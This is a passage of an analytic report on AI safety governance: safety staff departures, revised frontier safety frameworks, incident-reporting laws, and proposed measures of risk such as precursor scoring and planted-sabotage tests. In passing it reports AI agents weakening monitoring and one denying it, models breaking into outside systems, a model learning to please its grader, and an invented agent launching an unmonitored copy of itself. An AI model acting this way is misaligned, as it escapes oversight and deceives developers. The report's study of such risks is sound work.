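Superalignment was the most ambitious of these teams. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team had therefore lost influence before OpenAI dissolved it. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, wrote in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier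 lab was ready for AGI.

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research, the second time in under two years that it had placed safety under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The departing head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had joined OpenAI in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024. His work included training methods for alignment and tests of dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain became interim head, at least the third person to lead the group in about two years.

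The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both accounts describe the same new arrangement, with separate people responsible for each subject.

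OpenAI may have lost a group that looked at all the dangers together. That could matter when dangers combine, for example if a model skilled at hacking also helps to automate its own development. Jain could still do this job, since all the leaders report to her, but she would have to do it alongside her other work as head of safety. At least some of the group's work survived, since OpenAI still tested its safeguards more heavily before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

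OpenAI lost an experienced safety leader in October when David Robinson left after three and a half years, having written the safety reports for 12 launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he said on leaving that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants. OpenAI said it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. The reports still exist, but someone who worked on that many consecutive launches also knows which objections recurred and which worries proved unfounded.

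In the same month, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The three disputed the decision in an open letter and warned that it could have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). If they are right, the damage goes well beyond the loss of three people, because colleagues who are afraid to raise concerns keep what they know to themselves, as NASA's staff did with some near misses.

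### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's better-known losses have been individuals who resigned over matters of conscience, rather than teams that were closed. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, resigned in September. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports his claim that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

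Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, considers this the main difference from earlier resignations, since both were key staff who hadn't left. Their presence is mildly reassuring about lost knowledge, because Anthropic still has people who see the danger. It is worrying in other ways, because by their own account they haven't been able to remove that danger.

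In contrast to OpenAI, Google DeepMind created a single organisation for AI safety and alignment in February 2024, combining its existing AGI safety team with newer groups.

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to its generative AI product group, and the company said it would keep investing in safe and responsible development. The team worked mostly on problems such as bias, so its break-up is weak evidence of how Meta handles catastrophic risks.

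A former xAI employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was "a dead org" at the company. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that safety was everyone's job. Everyone can share responsibility for safety, as pilots, mechanics and the safety department do in aviation. But airlines also employ investigators whose job is to remember past failures, and it isn't clear who would do that at a company without dedicated safety staff.

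### Where the people went

Someone who leaves one developer can still make another's models safer. Leike took his alignment work to Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. OpenAI hired a head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026.

Former OpenAI staff also helped to build the organisations that now check the developers' work. Paul Christiano founded the research centre from which METR grew, and later led AI safety at the American government's institute. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, had both worked at OpenAI. Brundage now runs an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Some of these moves have probably made the industry as a whole safer, because an expert at an evaluator may see several companies' models instead of just one's.

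Argote and colleagues found that shipyards which started later were more productive from the beginning, apparently because they had learned from earlier yards. Once a yard was in production, it no longer seemed to benefit from what other yards learned. If AI companies are similar, staff who leave help new organisations more than established competitors.

Departing staff can't take everything with them. They aren't allowed to take code, logs or reports of unpublished incidents, which often contain the most useful lessons. Until May 2024, OpenAI also had many departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, with their shares at stake. The British bomb project showed that a handful of people can't bring with them the knowledge of the thousands they worked with.

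Departing safety researchers can also increase the danger if they found a company that builds frontier models. They bring their knowledge to it, but they add a competitor. Anthropic's founding made AI safer overall only if its safety work has outweighed its effect on the pace of development, which can't be judged from staff movements.

### How many people stay

Few figures on safety staffing are public, and they show different trends. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described people giving up individually rather than leaving in an organised way. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, by contrast, wrote that month that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024.

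Across whole companies, the investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of employees at Anthropic were still there two years after being hired, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, about 4% of OpenAI's staff and 2% of Anthropic's leave in the 78 days of a typical generation. Ordinary turnover is therefore too slow to explain much loss of knowledge between generations. A fall from 30 people to 16 within months could explain more, because there may be nobody left to hand the work to.

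DeepMind's two increases together nearly doubled the team in under two years, so close to half of its members were new even if nobody had left. The new members, however skilled, couldn't remember why their colleagues had made a decision in 2022. A company's safety headcount can therefore rise while the average experience of its safety staff falls, and neither figure alone is enough to tell whether the company still has the knowledge it needs.

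Merging teams can also help or hurt safety. Safety researchers who work next to the people training a model can spot a problem early and get it fixed, as Anthropic did when it adjusted Mythos Preview's training several times. But they also depend on managers who want the model to ship. NASA's safety staff were in that position before both accidents. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a weakened safety system that could do little except approve the risk assessments it was given. The main things to find out about a merged team are who can delay a launch and whether that person's bonus or promotion depends on it going ahead.

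### Whether departures have led to failures

Most of the 2026 incidents that OpenAI has published happened in May or June, and its models broke into Hugging Face before the company divided up the Preparedness team's work, so neither of July's reorganisations can have caused them. The departures of 2024 came early enough to have contributed, but so much else changed at OpenAI over the next two years that nobody could isolate their effect from the dates alone.

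xAI provides a closer match. In January 2026 CNN reported that three members of its small safety team had left in the weeks before its chatbot, Grok, began producing sexualised images of real people on a large scale. CNN also cited a source who said Musk had long been unhappy with restrictions on Grok. If so, the same attitude could have driven the staff away and weakened the safeguards, and the images might have appeared even if all three had stayed.

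To link a safety failure convincingly to someone's departure, an investigator would have to show more than that one followed the other. They would have to show that the person knew about the weakness or used to perform the check that failed, and that nobody took over. Developers could make this possible by recording who was responsible for each safeguard just before an incident and a year earlier. Until then, the case that AI companies are losing safety knowledge rests mainly on analogies, which suggest that losing authority is at least as dangerous as losing staff.

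## Rules, commitments and proposals to slow development

A company can retain safety lessons after the people who learned them leave if it turns those lessons into enforced rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the protections it plans to add when a model has them. Changes between versions suggest that the companies have become better at disclosing risk but less willing to promise to stop development.

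| Company | Main additions | Main things dropped or loosened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Risk reports, public safety goals, coverage of internal models, limited outside review | The promise to pause, fixed protections for much stronger models, testing every three months |
| OpenAI | Misalignment during internal use | Persuasion as a tracked danger, the ban on releasing models above "medium" risk |
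| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation, large internal deployments, earlier warning levels, stronger security | Commitments to pause |

The last entry comes from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reports that outside reviewers found all three companies and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pause commitments.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

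Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out the protections required at different levels of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if they weren't ready. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build its filters against biological and chemical weapons, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

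In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because three months left teams too little time to improve the tests. It also admitted that one round had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The reason for the longer interval was sensible, but at the recent pace more than two generations of models appear in six months.

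Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) removed the promise to pause. The policy explains this as a collective action problem: if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

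Anthropic had also found it much harder than expected to judge whether its models had reached the thresholds at which it was supposed to stop. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

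In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They point out that the old promise was never absolute, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. The promise also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. They prefer honesty about this to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. But they still think that dropping the promise makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and that a report admitting high risk won't alarm people as much as a pause would. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a harsher reaction from many close observers, who believe that Anthropic broke its commitments.

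The timing gives some support to the worry about incentives. On 10 February, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for automated research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold, along with the duty to publish a case that the misalignment risks beyond it were acceptable. Anthropic adjusted the remaining threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, in April and July. The July change excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic gave a defensible reason for each change, but thresholds that change as models approach them are a poor way to compare one generation with the next.

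Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in July, improved disclosure by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. This shortens the time a powerful internal model can go unreported, though the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that judgement. The policy requires outside review only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out too much for readers to judge it, or if the company's oversight trust asks for a review.

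Anthropic has also met some of its published goals. One was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but it did compare the method with outsiders' work.

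Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, where the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest.

Anthropic has since paused some releases without having promised to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic can therefore act cautiously without a binding promise, but it can also resume releases whenever it likes.

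### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Before OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable protections, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version's requirements for reducing risk as stronger. A forum essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use, but argues that it is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

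OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying the danger didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. It planned to handle the problem through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, partly because the old framework's "critical" level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework five months later.

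OpenAI later addressed the danger again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to show how it meets new legal requirements. The framework includes risk levels for harmful manipulation, probably because the European Union's code of practice names manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess.

Google DeepMind's framework has mostly become broader. Its September 2025 version extended to large internal deployments of models that are good at AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, reports that the company now assesses some risks before they reach a critical level and has raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic, by contrast, excluded sophisticated insiders from its own standard in May 2025, the month the standard first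 took effect. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting unguarded access, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model.

### Laws on frameworks and incidents

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require the largest developers to keep a safety framework and report serious incidents. Developers can't rewrite these requirements as they can a voluntary framework.

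| Law | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for reporting an incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Duties began on 2 August 2025, enforcement on 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |

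The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries matter for learning because the public can't see internal models, and the incidents of 2026 showed that such models can do damage.

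SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach and the intrusions into other companies' systems probably didn't qualify. If the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August, two weeks before it told Australia. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring came closer to qualifying, because one of them then denied doing so.

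The law will therefore miss many small failures that could be early signs of a large one. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents, but it won't identify the developers or models involved, so it won't show whether newer generations are safer.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Its main elements are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns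 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the auditors must check. Auditors could still reduce the reliance on self-reporting, provided they can see unreleased models and publish what they find.

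### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has reviewers grade the companies' safety practices for its *AI Safety Index*. The July 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score (A+ = 4.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
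| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four got worse grades, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. Small differences can change a grade, though, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. The lowest marks were for existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks. No company did better than a D+ in that category, and six of the nine failed.

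The grades describe companies' practices, not the danger of their models. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns against reading them as proof that a model performs safely. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company could gain marks for reporting a growing risk. Anthropic kept its C+ even though it had dropped its promise to pause since the previous edition. The index is better evidence that safety practices across the industry aren't improving quickly, which is worrying because capability is improving quickly.

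### Proposals to give safety work more time

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

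Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation in November. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The legislation would also limit how fast AI could improve AI. He still opposes stopping development altogether, because he thinks that it isn't feasible, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and that people would lose large benefits.

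His suggested speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Parekh notes that the wait Anthropic has adopted for itself is much shorter, at 14 days. With generations 78 days apart, if the wait began at release and the next model still arrived on schedule, a 14-day wait would leave the new model 64 days to work on its successor. A 60-day wait would leave 18 days, and a 90-day wait would leave none.

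People and older models could continue development during the wait. The benefit depends on how the developer uses the time. If the new model were also barred from safety research, the wait would slow both capability gains and safety learning. Exempting safety research would favour safety learning, but it would give the model access to research it might sabotage.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This has an advantage over a fixed wait because it ties progress to evidence of safety. But it needs a reliable measure of ability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity. Kaplan replied for Anthropic that perplexity is easy to game and would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which it leaves out. If he is right, the limits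 could encourage the kind of training in which o3 became more inclined to please its grader.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules to protect itself from competitors. The charge is plausible for audits and embedded evaluators, which would cost small developers proportionally more, although Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would mainly slow companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

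Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

The hardest objection to answer is that the waits might bind only some developers. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking. A wait of two or three months at every generation could erase much of that lead within a year, depending on how much it slowed progress. Amodei's September plan therefore included safety coordination with China as well as continued export controls on it, and the employees' letter asked for an international effort from the start.

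## Measures that could show which way the risk is moving

Any rule that ties development to evidence of safety needs a measure that can show a change in risk before a catastrophe happens. No AI model has caused a catastrophe so far, but that is almost no evidence of whether the risk is rising or falling.

Suppose the first of five generations has a hazard of 0.1%, and the hazard then either doubles or halves with each new generation. If it doubles, the chance of getting through all five without a catastrophe is

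$$0.999 \times 0.998 \times 0.996 \times 0.992 \times 0.984 \approx 0.969$$

If it halves, the chance is

$$0.999 \times 0.9995 \times 0.99975 \times 0.999875 \times 0.9999375 \approx 0.998$$

The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another, is 0.998 ÷ 0.969, or about 1.03. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would end up only 50.7% confident that the hazard was falling, even though the fifth generation is 256 times as dangerous under one hypothesis as under the other.

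Waiting for more generations gives stronger evidence, but only after the risk could already be very high. After ten generations without a catastrophe the ratio reaches 3.6, but if the hazard had been doubling, the tenth generation alone would have had a 51% chance of causing one. Survival also can't show that the hazard is rising, because each generation that passes without a catastrophe is at least slight evidence that it is falling.

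Precursors are far more common than catastrophes, so they can show a trend sooner. Suppose one precursor in 10,000 turns into a catastrophe. A hazard of 0.1% per generation then corresponds to ten expected precursors. In the next generation, we should expect 20 if the hazard doubles and five if it halves. If precursors occur independently, observing six would favour a halved hazard over a doubled one by about 800 to 1.

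That result assumes that a precursor is equally likely to lead to a catastrophe with either model. If it were four times as likely to do so with the newer model, five precursors would mean that the hazard had doubled rather than halved. The count alone couldn't show which had happened.

### How the American nuclear regulator scores near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim is to estimate the risk from all American reactors over a given period, not the risk from each plant. We want a similar estimate for a whole generation of AI models.

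For each event, analysts estimate how likely it was to lead to core damage, meaning serious damage to overheated reactor fuel. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) distinguishes two cases. If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that disruption. If a safety system was broken but wasn't needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A result of at least one in a million generally makes an event a precursor, and a result of at least one in 1,000 makes it a significant precursor.

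The analysts start from a risk model of the particular plant and change it to match what happened. They then work out how likely the remaining protections, including the operators' attempts at recovery, were to fail. They also check whether other equipment was out of action at the same time, because two overlapping faults can be much more dangerous than either alone. A second analyst reviews the work, and the company that runs the plant gets 30 days to comment on the analysis of a precursor before it is final.

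In 2002, for example, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cracked nozzles and a damaged reactor vessel head, and two of the systems that would have dealt with a leak might also have failed. The core was never damaged, but the NRC scored the combination at 0.006, or about 1 in 170. Of 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, only 262 scored above one in a million and 26 above one in 1,000, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*.

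The scores matter because a count alone can mislead. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began, but two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Neither the number of precursors nor their total risk showed a significant trend within the decade, which the NRC takes as a sign that its oversight remains effective. This seems generous, because two such large precursors in ten years are consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per decade, so the risk could have changed a lot without anyone detecting it.

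### Scoring an AI incident

Both of the NRC's cases have equivalents in AI. When a model breaks into an outside company's system, the remaining protections have to contain the incident, as they do when a reactor loses power. Anthropic's missing biological filters are more like a broken safety system that, as far as anyone knows, was not needed while it was broken. The NRC's method would still score the gap for as long as it lasted.

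In an invented incident, an agent working on a routine task starts an unauthorised copy of itself on a server its developer doesn't monitor. Two days later an engineer notices an odd bill and shuts the copy down. The analyst takes the launch and the lack of monitoring as given, then estimates the chance of each further step towards a catastrophe. The last column shows the same incident with a newer model.

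| Further step | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody notices the copy for months | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The copy pursues a harmful aim | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| It gets enough money and computing power to survive elsewhere | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
| It causes a catastrophe before anyone stops it | 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| All four, giving the incident's score | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |

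The engineer noticed, but the analyst still counts the chance that nobody would have, so as not to mistake luck for success. The newer model is less likely to have a harmful aim, but the incident is four times as dangerous because the model could do more with its freedom. Adding up the scores of all the incidents in a generation gives a rough estimate of that generation's hazard from this kind of route to harm.

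Reactor designs change slowly, so most of a plant's risk model stays valid from one event to the next. With AI, analysts would have to score each kind of incident again for every generation. Tests could supply some of the numbers, such as hacking tests for the third row of the table. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly proposes estimating a risk model's parameters from benchmark scores, incident reports and other measurable indicators. To keep results comparable over time, it leaves out benchmarks that rely on another AI system to score the answers, a rule that would exclude Anthropic's behavioural audit.

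Analysts would still have to use judgement to fill in the last row. But if their estimates are off by the same factor for both models, the comparison between generations is still right. A more serious problem is that some catastrophes might have no precursors. If a model hid its aims until it could achieve them, the total score could be at its lowest just before the danger peaked.

### Eight measures

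Precursor scores would probably be the best single measure, but they require incident data that developers mostly keep private. The first table lists what each hypothesis predicts for eight measures, assuming the amount of searching and outside scrutiny stays the same. Precursor scores could serve as the severity weights in its first row.

| Measure | If the hazard is falling | If the hazard is rising | How early it would move |
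| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity-weighted incidents, per agent-hour and in total | The total falls despite heavier use | The total rises, even if the hourly rate falls | Late, often months after release |
| Share of failures caught before harm | Rises | Falls | Before release, if developers plant failures |
| Share of failures found by outsiders | Falls | Rises | Late |
| Recurrence of known failures | The same fault and similar ones both become rarer | Similar faults keep appearing | Before release, if developers rerun old incidents |
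| Time from discovery to fix, divided by time between generations | Stays well below 1 | Approaches or passes 1 | Within a generation |
| Expert hours needed to defeat safeguards | Rise faster than attackers' abilities | Level off or fall | Before release |
| Gap between behaviour in tests and in use | Stays small | Widens | Weeks after internal use begins |
| Retention of experienced safety staff | Stays high | Falls | Possibly a year or more ahead |

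The second table covers the practical side.

| Measure | Who holds the data | How a developer could game it | Can outsiders compute it today? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity-weighted incidents | Developers | Look less hard, or rate incidents as minor | No, since few disclosures include hours of use |
| Share caught before harm | Developers | Plant failures that are easy to catch | No |
| Share found by outsiders | Developers, evaluators and victims | Give outsiders less access | Roughly, from published cases |
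| Recurrence | Developers, and evaluators with access to the models | Define each fault narrowly | Partly, from system cards |
| Time to fix | Developers | Close a case before the fix works | Only for a few incidents |
| Expert hours | Developers and the AI Security Institute | Protect only the topics that testers try | Partly, since the institute doesn't name the systems |
| Gap between tests and use | Developers | Monitor real use less closely than tests | No |
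| Staff retention | Developers | Give newcomers senior safety titles | Roughly, from public profiles |

The share of safety problems found by outsiders is one of the easiest measures to estimate but one of the hardest to interpret, because it also rises when outsiders get better access, which should make AI safer. Staff retention is an early sign but an indirect one, because staff can stay even as they lose their authority.

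### Counting incidents properly

OpenAI has come fairly close to publishing an incident rate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 set off moderate alerts, or fewer than one in 10,000, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session set off an alert at the highest level. To show a trend, OpenAI would have to publish these figures for each model and leave out the deliberate tests. It would also have to report how many hours each model worked, because a model has more chances to misbehave in a long session than in a short one.

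Anthropic's figure of 141,006 test runs has a similar weakness. US Congressman Greg Casar's office sent a follow-up letter asking the company which period, models and types of test the runs covered.

Severity needs a common scale too. METR scores its 44 documented incidents on overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (its efforts to avoid detection), and 25 involve both. The scores describe the agent's conduct but not how close the incident came to a disaster, so they could help with the second row of the invented example but not the third or fourth.

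Wider monitoring also raises the incident count, and in August Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Developers could correct for this by comparing two independent ways of finding incidents. Suppose a monitor finds 60 incidents and staff report 20, including 15 that the monitor also found. The monitor caught 75% of the incidents that staff noticed. If it caught the same share of the rest, there were about 80 incidents in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. OpenAI has made part of this comparison, and according to SecurityBrief New Zealand its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. But both the monitor and the staff would probably miss a well-hidden incident, so this method tends to underestimate the total.

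### Planted failures and repeated ones

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies that use AI to develop AI. For one of them, a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden flaws or falsify test results in a copy of its normal working environment, then counts how many of these attempts its oversight catches. Because the company planted the failures itself, it knows exactly how many there are to find. The test therefore directly estimates how leaky the safeguards are, which is $m$ in the formula for the hazard.

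The newest model should play the saboteur, because replaying an older model's attempts would repeat the mistake of testing new models with old jailbreaks. If the safeguards caught 95% of one model's attempts but only 90% of its successor's, the share they missed would have doubled, even if the developer had added more monitors in between. Chan and colleagues caution that the artificial setting makes the exercise less realistic. The exercise also can't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without instructions.

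To measure real failures, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies randomly sample AI-generated code and analysis and record each defect, its severity, who had reviewed the work and whether anyone found the defect before the work went into use. They expect this to take the most effort of their oversight measures. People can also disagree about what counts as a defect in research, and some defects become apparent only much later.

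The most direct test of safety learning is whether past faults recur in new models, because the developer has already had the chance to learn from them. Developers have so far been better at fixing a specific fault than at preventing similar ones, so the measure needs two parts. The developer would rerun past incidents on each new model, and outsiders would write variations and keep them secret from the developer. If the failure rate fell from 40% to zero on the original incident but only from 40% to 35% on the variations, the developer would have fixed the specific fault but made little progress on the underlying problem.

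### Repairs that take longer than a generation

A fault left unfixed in one generation can carry over to the next. Suppose each generation brings 20 new faults, and the developer fixes half of all open faults before the next generation arrives. It will eventually face 40 open faults in each generation. If generations get shorter and the developer has time to fix only a third of them, the number eventually rises to 60, even though staff work as fast as before.

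Developers should also report how long a fault existed before anyone found it, because it can be fixed quickly after going undetected for a long time. Anthropic's missing filters went unnoticed for about eleven months, or 4.3 generations at the company's recent pace. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach within 54 days, or about 0.8 of a generation at its pace.

### Comparing tests with use

The difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use is a check on several of the other measures, because a model that recognises tests can look safer without being safer. To measure this difference, a developer could recreate situations from real use as tests and compare how often the model misbehaves in the tests and in the original situations.

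| Invented example | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misconduct in use | 0.020% | 0.012% |
| Misconduct in matching tests | 0.010% | 0.002% |
| Rate in use divided by rate in tests | 2 | 6 |

The newer model improved by 80% in the tests but only 40% in use. A developer that looked only at the tests would be too optimistic about this model, and the gap is a reason to trust the same tests less for the next one. Developers can make this comparison only after people start using a model, which is a reason to begin with closely monitored internal use.

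### Signs that come before failures

Many of these measures record failures that have already happened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes this criticism of the defect records that Chan and colleagues propose, and suggests also checking whether people understand the work that AI does for them. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, and the staff responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it and delay any release that depended on it until they could.

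A fall in the share of audits that staff pass could give an early warning, since people who don't understand a piece of work are less likely to notice its flaws. The measure is also unusually hard to game in a harmful way, because staff who study to pass an audit will understand their work better.

AI developers' understanding of their own work may already be declining. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that, under the definition used, a person supervises and approves the results but doesn't have to understand them. They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This is weaker evidence than an audit would be, because better code might also need fewer comments.

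Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up capabilities research. This measure could change before any in the tables, because a difference in speed would affect future models. Companies could start with staff surveys and tests on both kinds of research. GPT-6 Astra's poorer work on tasks described as safety research is a discouraging early result of this kind.

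### Turning measurements into decisions

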